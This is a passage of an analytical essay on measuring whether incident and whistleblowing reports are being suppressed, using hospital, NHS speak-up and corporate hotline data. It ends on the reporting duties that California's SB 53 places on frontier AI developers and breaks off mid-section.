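Surveys suggest that managers affect willingness to report. Lee and Dahinten (2021), in *Psychological Safety as a Mediator*, surveyed 526 South Korean nurses and found that those with more inclusive managers were more willing to report errors, partly because they felt safer speaking up. But the nurses answered all the questions in one survey, so those who were generally content may have given favourable answers throughout. The link between feeling safe to speak up and patient safety is less clear. The review *Psychological safety and patient safety* found a significant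 relationship in only five of nine studies, and even those results depended on which outcome the researchers measured.

### 5.9 million English reports

The NHS in England has collected incident reports from its hospitals in a national database since 2003. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) analysed 5,879,954 reports from 148 hospital trusts, the organizations that run one or more hospitals. The people who filed the reports judged that 70.3% of the incidents caused no harm and 0.9% caused severe harm or death.

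The trusts filed 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005, and more than a million a year by 2013. Most of the growth must have come from trusts joining the system and staff learning to use it, since hospitals are very unlikely to have become dozens of times more dangerous in a decade.

Howell and colleagues compared trusts' reporting rates in 2011 with other measures, including a national survey of NHS staff, to find out what distinguishes hospitals that file many reports. The typical trust filed 5.9 reports per 100 admissions. The table shows some of the correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

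| Measure | Correlation with reporting rate | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital mortality, adjusted for how ill patients were | −0.01 | No |
| Staff had seen an incident in the last month | 0.09 | No |
| Staff had reported an incident in the last month | 0.18 | Yes |
| Staff said the trust encouraged reporting | 0.26 | Yes |
| Staff said the trust told them about incidents | 0.23 | Yes |
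| Staff said the trust kept reports confidential | 0.17 | Yes |
| Staff said the trust punished people involved in incidents | −0.18 | Yes |

Reporting rates were higher where staff felt encouraged and lower where they expected punishment, but had no clear relation to how many staff had seen an incident. This fits Edmondson's explanation. However, all the correlations are weak, and even the largest, 0.26, accounts for only about 7% of the variation in trusts' rankings. With 148 trusts, chance can easily produce a gap like the one between 0.09 and 0.18, so the figures do not prove that seeing incidents matters less than being willing to report them. The question about seeing incidents also did not distinguish between staff who had seen one incident and staff who had seen ten.

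The lack of a relation between reporting rates and mortality is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Howell and colleagues acknowledge that the mortality index is only weakly related to the number of avoidable deaths. The index therefore cannot show whether reporting rates reflect safety. They still advise regulators not to judge a hospital's safety by its reporting rate.

The study's abstract links more reports to fewer legal claims, but its regression table shows no detectable relation between claims per bed and all reports. Trusts with more claims did report more incidents that harmed patients. They may have harmed more patients, or, as Howell and colleagues suggest, staff may write up an injury when they expect the patient to sue, to have a record from the time. If so, fear of a lawsuit increases reports of harm, unlike fear of the employer, which reduces them.

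Trusts with more doctors per bed reported less harm. Staffing varied by up to 0.23 doctors per bed across the middle half of trusts, and a difference of that size corresponds to about 0.4 fewer harm reports per 100 admissions, compared with a typical rate of about 1.7. Having more doctors may have made care safer, but doctors also file fewer reports than other staff, so the difference may partly reflect the mix of staff available to report.

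### How the reporter's profession changes the severity mix

In the English data, reports filed by doctors had about three times the odds of concerning a death as reports filed by others, but only about 9% higher odds of concerning harm of any kind. Howell and colleagues suggest that doctors may feel more responsible for reporting a death than a near miss. Reports from pharmacies had three times the odds of involving no harm. Pharmacists check prescriptions before patients receive the drugs, so they catch many errors before they cause harm.

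The severity mix can therefore change just because different people report. Suppose doctors at a group of hospitals file 4,000 reports a year, of which 0.45% are about deaths, and other staff file 36,000, of which 0.15% are about deaths. The table shows what happens if the number of reports from one group changes while that group's severity mix stays the same.

| Change | All reports | Reports of deaths | Share about deaths |
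|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 | 72 | 0.18% |
| Doctors file twice as many | 44,000 | 90 | 0.20% |
| Other staff file half as many | 22,000 | 45 | 0.20% |
| Doctors stop reporting | 36,000 | 54 | 0.15% |

A successful campaign to get doctors to report raises the share of reports that involve deaths exactly as much as a collapse in reporting by everyone else. If doctors stop reporting, the hospitals seem to have become safer, because total reports fall by 10% and reported deaths fall by 25%.

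Calculating the severity mix separately for each profession solves this problem, because a change in which professions report does not affect the mix within each one. But the English database recorded the reporter's profession in only 16% of reports. Staff who filled in that field may differ from those who left it blank, and if more people start filling it in, the mix of professions may seem to have changed when it has not. The missing data would also make the effective number of reporting teams less reliable if an analyst calculated it for professions instead of teams.

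Reports of deaths were also too rare to be useful at a single trust. The trusts reported 688 in 2011, an average of fewer than five each.

### Staff who file nothing in a year

To judge whether suppression has stopped staff from reporting, a hospital needs to know how many were not reporting before. Recent surveys suggest that it is often about half.

- Fekadu, Muir and colleagues (2025), in *Patient safety culture in resource-limited healthcare settings*, surveyed 582 staff at five Ethiopian hospitals in 2024. Over the previous year, 56% had reported no incident and 25% had reported one or two.
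- In *Nurses’ Perception of Safety Culture in Medical−Surgical Units in Hospitals*, a survey of four Saudi hospitals, 50% of nurses had reported nothing in a year and a third had reported one or two incidents.
- Khalek, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ knowledge and practice on patient safety in tertiary medical college hospitals*, surveyed 4,982 nurses at eight hospitals in Bangladesh in 2025. Nearly half (48.6%) said they never used the incident form.

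Staff may fail to report for reasons other than fear, so these figures do not measure fear. In Bangladesh, 74% of the nurses said they knew about their hospital's reporting system, but only 10% could identify the correct way to report an adverse event. In Ethiopia, 60 people commented on obstacles to patient safety. Of these, 17 said there was no reporting system, and 12 mentioned poor management support and a culture of blame. Some of the staff who filed no reports may also have had nothing to report.

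The Ethiopian survey shows that a minority of staff file most of the reports. If everyone had been equally likely to file each report, and 56% had filed none, only about 2% would have filed three or more, but 19% did. Some staff report more because more goes wrong where they work, and others because they are in the habit. A hospital may therefore depend on a small group of regular reporters, and its number of reports may drop sharply when a few of them leave, even if nobody has become more afraid to report.

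### How one hospital's reports changed over 16 years

*Change in the Number of Patient Safety Reports* (Koike, Ito and colleagues, 2022) followed a large Japanese teaching hospital from 2004, when it introduced electronic reporting, to early 2020. The hospital said it would not blame people for incidents they reported, trained all its staff every year and published a monthly newsletter that encouraged reporting. The researchers divided 96,332 reports into three periods and compared the number per employee at each level of severity.

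| Severity | From 2004–2007 to 2008–2015 | From 2008–2015 to 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses and incidents without harm | Rose | Rose again |
| Minor, temporary effects that needed close observation | No clear change | No clear change, but higher than in 2004–2007 |
| Harm that needed minor or major treatment | No clear change | Rose |
| Intensive care, permanent harm or death | No clear change | No clear change |

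Koike and colleagues interpret this as trust growing in two stages. Staff first began to report events that had hurt nobody, since these carried little risk of blame. Years later they also reported incidents that had harmed a patient. Reports about procedures such as operations, where a reporter might incriminate a colleague, also increased only in the last period.

This makes it less certain that suppression removes minor reports first. If staff need more trust to report harm than to report a near miss, they might stop reporting moderate harm first when trust falls. The share of serious reports would then fall at first instead of rising. But the types of report that staff were last to start filing as trust grew may not be the first they stop filing as it falls, and one hospital is weak evidence for a general rule.

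The study also has no outside check on how many incidents occurred. The hospital may have performed more risky procedures in later years. The researchers counted reports rather than incidents, and the hospital encouraged staff from different professions to report the same incident separately. If a serious incident involves more professions than a minor one, it may produce more reports, and better cooperation between professions could then raise the share of reports that are serious even if the incidents themselves did not change.

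The number of the most serious reports may have stayed steady because staff had always reported such events, or because they never became more willing to report them. Koike and colleagues attribute it to how rare the events were. *Descriptive Epidemiology of Safety Events at an Academic Medical Center* (Marra, Algwizani and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this difficulty with three years of reports from a university hospital in Iowa, which counted death and permanent harm as serious.

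| Year | All reports | Serious events | Serious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 8,911 | 15 | 0.17% |
| 2015 | 10,663 | 7 | 0.07% |
| 2016 | 12,243 | 15 | 0.12% |

The serious share of reports fell by more than half and then nearly doubled. Marra and colleagues found the first drop statistically significant, but the three annual counts together are compatible with a constant average of about 12 serious events a year. Anyone who applied the severity test in 2015 or 2016 would have been interpreting random variation. The hospital had more than 30,000 reports, but only 37 were of serious events, the class that matters most for the test.

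### Whether hospitals learn of the gravest harm

The severity test assumes that people almost always report the most serious events. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has twice collected evidence on this by comparing patients' medical records with what hospitals knew. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) used a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly serves older people.

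1. Nurses searched the patients' records for signs of harm. Investigators also flagged patients who had returned to hospital within 30 days or whose insurance claims listed a condition that had developed after admission.
2. Physicians examined the flagged cases and identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient.
3. The investigators asked each hospital whether its incident reporting systems contained the event, and received answers about 293 of them.

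The hospitals had captured only 40, or 14%. The table shows the results for some classes of event, which may overlap.

| Class of event | Events | Captured |
|---|---|---|
| All harm | 293 | 40 (14%) |
| Permanent disability or death | 18 | 2 (11%) |
| Harm related to catheters | 17 | 1 (6%) |
| Conditions for which Medicare refuses extra payment | 8 | 1 (13%) |
| Events on a national list of serious reportable events | 5 | 0 |

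The missing events included a fatal case of septic shock and four deaths from bleeding after patients received blood thinners. Because the most severe class had only 18 events, the true capture rate could be as low as 1% or as high as 35%.

Hospitals may have captured some events without telling the investigators, because the investigators asked two years later and some hospitals may have worried about liability. But the result fits a 2007 English review of case notes, cited by Howell and colleagues, which found that the national database contained only 5% of the errors that had harmed patients.

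The severity mix did not show that reports were missing. Permanent disability and death made up 6% of all the harm in the American sample and 5% of the harm that the hospitals had captured. Someone who saw only the 40 captured events would have been roughly right about how severe the harm was, but would not have known that there was seven times as much of it.

Staff had reported every fall. A fall happens at a particular moment, and hospitals train staff to report it. A blood clot or an infection develops over days, and staff may not notice that the treatment caused it. A death can go unreported for the same reason. Everyone on the ward knows that the patient has died, but somebody must recognize that medical care contributed. Deaths at work are a better reference category because nobody has to judge whether a fatal fall from a scaffold was work-related.

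Fear does not seem to have been the main reason for the missing reports. Hospital administrators thought that staff had not regarded 62% of all the events as reportable, for example because they saw no error or considered the harm a normal side effect. Another 25% were of kinds that staff usually reported but had missed this time, which administrators put down to lack of time or the belief that a colleague would report them. But these explanations come from administrators, who may not know or admit that their staff are afraid.

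Nurses filed 31 of the 40 reports, so hospitals learned mainly about harm that nurses could see and may have heard less about errors in diagnosis or surgery.

### More events captured, but not more of the serious ones

The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients who had left hospital in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) reports that hospitals missed 49% of harm events, down from 86%. Hospitals answered questions about 266 events and had captured 94 (35%), according to a companion memo by a deputy inspector general, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (Maxwell, 2025). Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that investigators could not tell whether hospitals had captured the remaining 16%.

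The improvement does not prove that staff had become more willing to report, because the newer figure also covers other surveillance systems, and hospitals had most often found the captured events through medical record reviews or real-time patient monitoring. Still, anyone counting captured events would have seen them rise from 14% to at least 35% of all harm, while the share of patients harmed went from 27% to 25%.

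Hospitals were again no more likely to capture adverse events, the more serious class, than temporary harm. But this comparison is weak evidence about deaths. In HHS OIG (2022), a presentation on the same sample of patients, 74% of the adverse events had consequences such as a transfer or another admission, 10% caused permanent harm and 10% contributed to a death. Hospitals could therefore have captured deaths much more often than other harm without greatly changing the capture rate for the whole class. The 2 out of 18 in the earlier study is still the more direct evidence.

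Hospitals also differed in what they counted as harm. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* notes that several required staff to report only events that led to serious injury or death. Such a hospital will have few reports, and a very high share of them will be serious, even if its staff are not afraid to report.

Regulators learn of even fewer events than hospitals do. Maxwell found that federal or state rules required hospitals to pass on 15 of the 94 captured events, but hospitals passed on only 5 of the 15. The others included two deaths and two cases of permanent harm. One patient died after waiting five days for surgery on dying intestinal tissue. Some hospitals misunderstood the rules. One did not report an infection because it believed the patient had arrived with it, although the infection had developed more than three days after admission. This is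 the same kind of reclassification as at Network Rail, and the hospital's motive is just as hard to establish.

### Comparing hospitals and following one hospital

If a hospital's staff have always been afraid to report, its number of reports and severity mix stay steady, so its past reports don't reveal the problem. Comparing it with similar hospitals may show that it files unusually few reports. Such comparisons can also link reporting to lasting differences in how managers treat staff, as the English survey did, and they include enough serious events to reduce the influence of chance.

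But hospitals also differ for reasons other than willingness to report. In Iowa, the serious share was 0.22% in intensive care and 0.10% elsewhere, so a hospital with more intensive care beds should have a higher share. American teaching hospitals missed 62% of harm events, while other hospitals missed 46%. The inspector general thought this might be because teaching hospitals provide more complex care. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* quotes the inspector general's warning that a harm event reportable at one hospital may not be reportable at another.

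Following one hospital over time removes most of these differences, as long as its patients, services and rules stay roughly the same. It can also show the order in which reports appear or disappear, which a single-year comparison cannot. Its weaknesses are that one hospital has few serious events and goes through many changes, such as a new electronic form or a safety campaign.

An analyst can compare changes in reporting across hospitals. If reports fall by 30% at one hospital and by 2% at similar ones in the same year, neither lasting differences between the hospitals nor a national change in the rules can explain the gap. Boone and van Ours used this approach to compare countries. This comparison still cannot show whether the hospital became safer or its staff became more afraid to report.

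To find that out, the hospital could review patients' records itself. At the rate found in the 2018 sample, the records of 200 older patients would contain about 78 harm events, enough to estimate a reporting probability of 35% to within about 10 percentage points. Two such reviews, one before and one after a fall in reports, would probably show whether the probability had halved. Each review would include only about five cases of permanent disability or death, far too few to check the reference category. To check that category, the hospital would do better to examine its deaths, because it already has a complete list of them. Howell and colleagues recommend that future studies use case notes to identify avoidable deaths and compare their number with the number of deaths that hospitals reported.

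## Anonymous reports and reporting delays in speak-up services and hotlines

Health workers in England who do not want to tell a manager about a problem can take it to a Freedom to Speak Up guardian. NHS trusts and other health organizations appoint guardians to hear concerns in confidence, from unsafe care to bullying. The National Guardian's Office, which trained and supported the guardians, has published nine years of figures on how many workers withheld their names.

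### Nine years of guardians' cases

The table uses *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* from the National Guardian's Office. The office uses "detriment" to mean bad treatment that workers believe they suffered because they spoke up. The last column covers only workers who gave feedback, which they did in about a quarter of cases in most years.

| Year | All cases | Named | Anonymous | Anonymous share | Cases with detriment | Would speak up again |
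|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 7,087 | 5,833 | 1,254 | 17.7% | 5.1% | – |
| 2018/19 | 12,244 | 10,753 | 1,491 | 12.2% | 4.6% | – |
| 2019/20 | 16,199 | 14,162 | 2,037 | 12.6% | 3.4% | 85.3% |
| 2020/21 | 20,388 | 18,009 | 2,379 | 11.7% | 3.1% | 84.6% |
| 2021/22 | 20,362 | 18,242 | 2,120 | 10.4% | 4.2% | 85.3% |
| 2022/23 | 25,209 | 22,843 | 2,366 | 9.4% | 4.0% | 83.2% |
| 2023/24 | 32,167 | 29,121 | 3,046 | 9.5% | 4.0% | 79.8% |
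| 2024/25 | 38,158 | 33,745 | 4,413 | 11.6% | 2.9% | 79.6% |
| 2025/26 | 37,770 | 33,105 | 4,665 | 12.4% | 2.9% | 75.9% |

By 2022/23 the anonymous share had roughly halved, which the National Guardian's Office took as a sign of "growing confidence in the guardian route", according to Pressat's *Highest numbers of speaking up cases raised with Freedom to Speak Up*. Two years later the share had risen again, but the office's *Annual Report April 2024* (2025) still described growing trust, this time because more people had come forward. Both readings may be right, but only if the number of cases is a better guide to trust than the anonymous share.

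About three quarters of the fall to 2023/24 came at the start of a new reporting year, when the share dropped from 17.7% in January to March 2018 to 11.4% in April to June. Trust usually grows more slowly than that, so a change in how guardians recorded cases is at least as likely to explain the drop as growing trust.

### Trust in being named or distrust of the channel

The anonymous share of reports can fall because people feel safer giving their names or because they distrust the channel and stop reporting. The numbers of named and anonymous cases are therefore more informative than the share. Named cases should rise by about as much as anonymous cases fall if people switch to giving their names, but not if they stop reporting.

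Between 2017/18 and 2023/24, anonymous cases more than doubled, while named cases grew fivefold. The national figures therefore give no sign that anonymous reporters were abandoning the service. But the service was growing quickly, so if anonymous reporters at one hospital had stopped reporting, new ones elsewhere would have more than replaced them in the total. The National Guardian's Office notes on its data page that the figures covered only NHS trusts in the first two years. Other organizations then added 167 cases in 2019/20 and 4,348 in 2024/25.

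Anonymous cases fell in only one year, 2021/22, when there were 259 fewer of them and 233 more named ones. The total hardly changed, as would happen if workers had switched from anonymous to named reporting. The share of workers who said they would speak up again also rose slightly, which suggests trust. But cases with detriment increased from 632 to 856, which could have frightened some people into silence while ordinary growth in the service added a similar number of named cases. The feedback and detriment figures therefore support opposite explanations for the fall in anonymous cases.

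Reports of retaliation are also an imperfect measure, because people must choose to make them. The share of cases with reported detriment fell from 4.0% to 2.9% in 2024/25. Anonymous workers may be unable or unwilling to tell a guardian what happened to them afterwards, so a rise in anonymity could lower this share even if retaliation did not change. But even if no anonymous worker ever reported detriment, the rise in anonymity would explain only about 0.1 of the 1.1 percentage point fall. For the rest, either retaliation became less common or named workers became less willing to mention it. The office acknowledged that not everyone who suffers detriment may report it, and that some guardians had said they suffered it themselves.

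### What staff said in surveys

The NHS Staff Survey also covers people who have never gone to a guardian, so it can show fear that doesn't appear in case numbers. The table compares the 2024 answers from an NHS England board paper with those in the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026).

| Share of staff who | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| feel safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice | 71.5% | 71.1% |
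| feel safe raising any concern | 61.8% | 61.5% |
| trust their organization to act on patient safety concerns | 56.8% | 55.5% |
| trust their organization to act on concerns in general | 49.5% | 47.6% |

Staff confidence that speaking up would achieve anything fell more than their confidence that it was safe. According to the office's report, three of the four measures fell by more than one point, which does not match these figures, so one of the declines in feeling safe may be larger than the table shows.

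Anonymous cases rose by 45% in 2024/25, compared with 16% for named cases. The survey gives little support to the idea that spreading fear caused this jump. The share of staff who felt safe raising clinical concerns was the same in 2024 as in 2023, and the share who felt safe raising any concern fell by only half a percentage point. But there were 1,367 additional anonymous cases, and the survey covered more than 200,000 nurses and midwives alone, so fear at a few dozen workplaces could have produced all the additional cases without noticeably changing the national average.

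Workers who stop believing that reports lead to action may also become more likely to report anonymously. Giving a name lets a worker answer questions and hear what happened, but these benefits matter little if nobody is going to investigate, and the risk of being named remains.

The number of cases is also hard to interpret because guardians are an additional route for people who cannot or will not use the normal ones. Guardians may receive more cases because workers trust them more or because workers trust their managers less. In its report on the 2024/25 data, the National Guardian's Office found that workers valued guardians but were losing confidence that their organizations would address concerns. As with nuclear workers who complain to a regulator, part of any increase may come from people who have given up on telling their employer.

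Several figures worsened in 2025/26. Named cases fell by 640 while anonymous cases rose by 252, and the survey's overall score for speaking up fell to a five-year low. The share of workers who said they would speak up again fell to 75.9%. The share answering "I don't know" rose from 9.3% to 14.3%, while the share answering "no" stayed near 3%. This pattern fits growing fear better than that of any earlier year, although the share of cases with detriment did not change. The new records system the office introduced in April 2025 may have affected the figures, but it cannot explain why anonymity began to rise a year earlier.

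### Which workers came forward

In the guardians' data, nurses and midwives account for about 28% of cases and administrative staff for about 20%. Excluding cases where the profession was unknown, the effective number of reporting groups was 5.6 in 2022/23 and 5.4 in 2025/26, so reporter diversity barely changed by this measure.

However, anonymity makes the measure less reliable. Cases from workers whose profession was unknown rose from 1,583 to 3,450 over the same period, while anonymous cases rose from 2,366 to 4,665. People who withhold their names may well withhold their profession too. If members of one profession had become more afraid than other workers, they could have kept reporting without stating their profession, and an analyst might have concluded that they had stopped reporting.

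Changes within each group are more informative than the effective number, but they can also mislead. In 2025/26, cases from estates and ancillary staff fell by 14%, too much to be due to chance alone, while total cases fell by 1%. But in the same year, the separate category for operational ambulance staff disappeared from the figures and the number of workers classed as "other" rose by 39%, so some of the missing estates and ancillary staff may have been reclassified.

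A breakdown by profession can also miss the people with the most to lose, because these figures count nurses on visas and temporary nurses simply as nurses. The office had grave concerns that overseas-trained workers were going unheard or even being silenced, and it published an article on how insecure visas keep health workers quiet. In the staff survey, however, internationally recruited workers expressed more trust than their British-recruited colleagues that their organizations would act.

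The share of cases involving patient safety also fell, from 32% in 2017/18 to 17.5% in 2025/26, although the number of such cases nearly tripled. If patient safety is treated as the more serious class, the mix became milder while guardians heard about more threats to patients. New categories also affected the counts. When figures for "inappropriate attitudes or behaviours" first appeared in 2022/23, bullying and harassment cases fell by 15% even though total cases rose by 24%. Guardians had probably moved some of the milder cases to the new category.

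### Anonymous reports to company hotlines

A much larger share of reports to company hotlines are anonymous. NAVEX, an American firm that sells hotlines and report-management software, compiles an annual benchmark from its clients' records. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organizations received in 2025. At the median organization, 55% of reports were anonymous, about the same as in the three previous years. Safecall (2026), another hotline provider, found that 56% of its own cases were anonymous.

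The share of reports made anonymously varies so much between organizations that the median is a poor standard for judging any one of them. It was 12% or less at a tenth of NAVEX's clients and 84% or more at another tenth. A survey by Australia's corporate regulator also found significant differences between companies, according to Clayton Utz's *ASIC's expectations for whistleblower programs*.

Much of the variation probably comes from which reports organizations count. At the median client, 71% of web reports and 50% of telephone reports were anonymous, compared with 3% of those that arrived in other ways, such as by email or in conversation with a manager. Suppose a company receives 100 reports by web and telephone, 60 of them anonymous. If it starts to log 100 conversations as well, three of them anonymous, the anonymous share falls from 60% to about 32%, even though people are no more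 willing to give their names.

This also explains most of the gap between hotlines and guardians, whom workers often meet in person. If guardians have begun to take more concerns through online forms, their anonymous share could have risen without workers becoming more afraid.

The anonymous share also depends on the method of averaging. The median gives every organization equal weight, however many reports it receives. Weighting the anonymous share for each type of concern by its frequency in NAVEX's data gives about 28% for all reports together. *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (Welch and Stubben, 2020) gives almost the same figure for more than 2 million earlier reports from NAVEX's clients, in which 71.5% of reporters disclosed their identity. A company that compares its own share with the wrong average could easily conclude that its staff are unusually trusting or unusually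 afraid.

Some differences in anonymity rates suggest that people report anonymously partly because they fear for their jobs. At the median organization, employees made 58% of their reports anonymously, compared with 45% for outsiders such as customers and suppliers, who usually depend less on the organization. Reports of harassment were also more often anonymous (41%) than reports of an imminent threat to people, animals or property (7%). A company that receives fewer harassment reports may therefore see its anonymous share fall, whether harassment has become rarer or victims have stopped reporting it.

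The share of anonymous reporters who return to the system to answer questions or check on progress is a more direct measure of trust in the channel. At the median organization in the benchmark, 31% returned in 2025, up from 26% the year before. People who believed that the system would expose them would be unlikely to come back. If a company's share of anonymous reports fell while a larger share of the remaining anonymous reporters returned, distrust of the channel would be a less convincing explanation for the fall. However, the return rate covers only people who trusted the channel enough to use it in the first place.

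### How many reports investigators confirm

Investigations at the median organization confirmed 44% of allegations at least in part, down from 46% in 2024. The median rate was 50% for named reports and 34% for anonymous ones. Investigators can ask a named reporter for more evidence, so this gap does not show that anonymous reporters are less truthful. NAVEX excludes reports that investigators closed for lack of information, which are probably more often anonymous.

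The share of reports that are confirmed could help interpret a fall in reports. If people have become afraid to report anything they cannot prove, the remaining reports should be better supported and the share should rise. But it would also rise if a clearer policy discouraged mistaken complaints, or if more reporters gave their names. At the benchmark's rates, a company whose anonymous share fell from 60% to 30% would see its confirmed share rise from about 40% to 45%, even if the quality of each kind of report, named and anonymous, stayed the same.

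Investigators confirmed only 16% of retaliation complaints, a far lower share than for most other concerns. These complaints made up 1.2% of all reports in 2025, up from just under 1% in 2022. NAVEX warns that few retaliation complaints do not necessarily mean a low risk of retaliation. The same problem arises with detriment in the NHS.

The client sample limits what can be learned about suppression from the benchmark. NAVEX includes only organizations with at least ten reports in the year, so it leaves out any company where almost everyone is too afraid to report. About 82% of the reports come from North America, and all the organizations pay for a reporting system. NAVEX also benefits commercially when companies see reports as valuable.

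### More reports and fewer lawsuits

Lawsuits and fines offer a partial check because they arise outside a company's own reporting system. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, two accounting researchers, used NAVEX data to test whether companies with more internal reports later faced more lawsuits and fines. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), their summary of the working paper, describes records from more than 900 listed companies. They used three measures of how actively each company used its system, including the number of reports.

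The table shows what they found for companies whose use of the system was one standard deviation higher.

| Period | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Following year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Following three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

Stubben and Welch published a peer-reviewed version in 2020. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, it links more reports to fewer lawsuits and to fewer and smaller government fines.

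Companies with more reports faced fewer lawsuits, whereas they should have faced more if the number of reports mainly reflected the number of problems. This suggests that differences in willingness to report, or in how well managers respond, outweigh differences in the number of problems. Fear of speaking up does not explain the result either, because if frightened employees both reported less and sued less, companies with few reports should also have had few lawsuits.

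The study does not establish that reporting prevents lawsuits, because good management may produce both many reports and few lawsuits. Companies that used their systems more were also more profitable, and those with weaker governance used them less. Stubben and Welch favour the explanation that reports let managers deal with problems early. If they are right, lawsuits are an imperfect measure of how much went wrong, since a company with more reports would face fewer lawsuits than one with the same problems and fewer reports.

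The relationship is also too weak to show whether reports are being suppressed at a single company. A 4% difference in lawsuits is far smaller than normal year-to-year variation, and a pattern across hundreds of companies does not explain why reports fell at one of them. The results are still a good reason not to treat a low count as reassuring.

Welch and Stubben also found in later work that employees with firsthand knowledge more often raised minor matters that affected themselves, such as a broken thermostat, while those with secondhand knowledge more often raised serious ones that implicated a colleague, such as suspected embezzlement. The secondhand reports were more useful for avoiding lawsuits and fines. If people with secondhand knowledge stopped reporting, a company could lose many of its most serious reports while the number of people reporting their own grievances stayed the same.

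### Days between an event and its report

There is much less evidence on reporting delay than on anonymity. NAVEX counts the days between an alleged incident and the report of it. At the median organization, the typical delay was eight days in 2025, as in the two previous years. The average delay was 24 days because a few reports arrive very late. For example, if nine reports take eight days each and the tenth takes 168, the average is 24.

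The table shows how the typical delay varies between organizations and kinds of concern. The ranges describe organizations, so individual reports vary more widely.

| Kind of concern | Median organization | Middle half of organizations | Middle 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting and auditing | 15 days | 5–47 days | 1–151 days |
| Misuse of assets | 9 days | 4–29 days | 1–67 days |
| Business integrity | 8 days | 3–22 days | 1–57 days |
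| Workplace conduct | 8 days | 3–19 days | 1–52 days |
| Environment, health and safety | 5 days | 2–12 days | 1–37 days |

NAVEX suggests that the delay can help to assess fear of retaliation, but the benchmark does not compare delays at organizations where people are more and less afraid. Late discovery explains the differences in the table at least as well. People usually notice an accident at once, while a false entry in the accounts may stay hidden until an audit. If fear were the main cause, reports about workplace conduct, which includes harassment and retaliation, should have some of the longest delays, but their typical delay is about half that for accounting reports. This is only weak evidence that fear is not the main cause, because the category also includes many disputes about pay and rudeness, and quick reports of these may mask slower reports of harassment.

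The delay that NAVEX measures has two parts:

reporting delay = time until someone discovers the event + time until that person reports it

Fear should mainly lengthen the time between noticing a problem and reporting it. Suppose an accountant finds a false invoice 20 days after a colleague filed it and reports it the next day, while a nurse sees a colleague steal drugs and worries about the consequences for 21 days before reporting it. Both reports have a delay of 21 days, but only the nurse's suggests fear. If better audits let the accountant find the invoice after five days, the average delay could fall even if the nurse's colleagues became more hesitant.

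Reporting delay is also hard to measure when misconduct is repeated. An employee who reports six months of bullying may give the date of the first incident or the most recent one, so the recorded delay may be six months or a single day.

Lee and Suen's model predicts that people who fear being the only accuser will wait to report, but the benchmark data can't be used to test this. Researchers would need to know the time from discovery to report, before and after something made people more afraid. A company could collect this by asking reporters when the event happened and when they learned of it. But anonymous reporters may leave the second date blank, because it could identify them if only a few people learned of the problem that day.

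## What AI developers' reporting channels record

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to run an anonymous channel for some safety concerns and to report the worst incidents to the state. The EU also collects incident reports from developers, and New York and Illinois will start in January 2027. To look for the four signs of suppression, an analyst would need to know how serious each event was, the reporter's team or role, whether the reporter gave a name, when the event happened and when the report arrived. These laws define reportable events in some detail but specify much less about what the records must contain.

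### Who may use California's internal channel

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as large and must run the anonymous channel. In late January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two companies publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI was large. Developers have trained many models since then, so the law probably covers more companies now.

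The channel must be open to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI considers this definition unclear. It could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. The law does not cover contractors, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Some of the people who see failures first may therefore have no right to use the channel.

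A covered employee may use it to report either of two things:

- The company's activities present a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
- The company has violated the state's rules for frontier developers, for example by ignoring its own published safety framework.

LawAI thinks that employees who are not covered can most likely use the channel too, but only for the second purpose.

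The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. Most near misses would not qualify either, so a channel that accepts only what the law requires will contain few minor reports to compare with the serious ones.

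An employee can use the channel if they believe in good faith that the information shows such a danger or violation, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they also have "reasonable cause" for that belief. LawAI warns that someone who meets the first standard but not the second could lawfully file an anonymous report and still have no claim under this provision if the company identified them. Anonymity therefore matters most to employees whose evidence is weak, as it often is for early warnings.

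### What the reporter and the directors learn

The company must tell the reporter every month how its investigation is going and what it has done in response. To update anonymous reporters, it needs a way to exchange messages with them without learning their names. It could then count how many of them return to read the updates, as NAVEX does in its benchmark.

At least once a quarter, the company must also share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the reporter has accused of wrongdoing, so the directors can see much more than outsiders. But SB 53 does not require the company to grade severity, record the reporter's team or note when the event happened. The company will still know whether a report is anonymous and roughly when it arrived, since it has to send monthly updates. Asking for the reporter's team would make the records more useful but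 could reveal who the reporter is, especially if only a few dozen employees are covered.

The law doesn't require companies to publish the number of disclosures or give it to the state.

### Incidents that developers must report to the state

All frontier developers, whether large or not, must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering them. There are four kinds:

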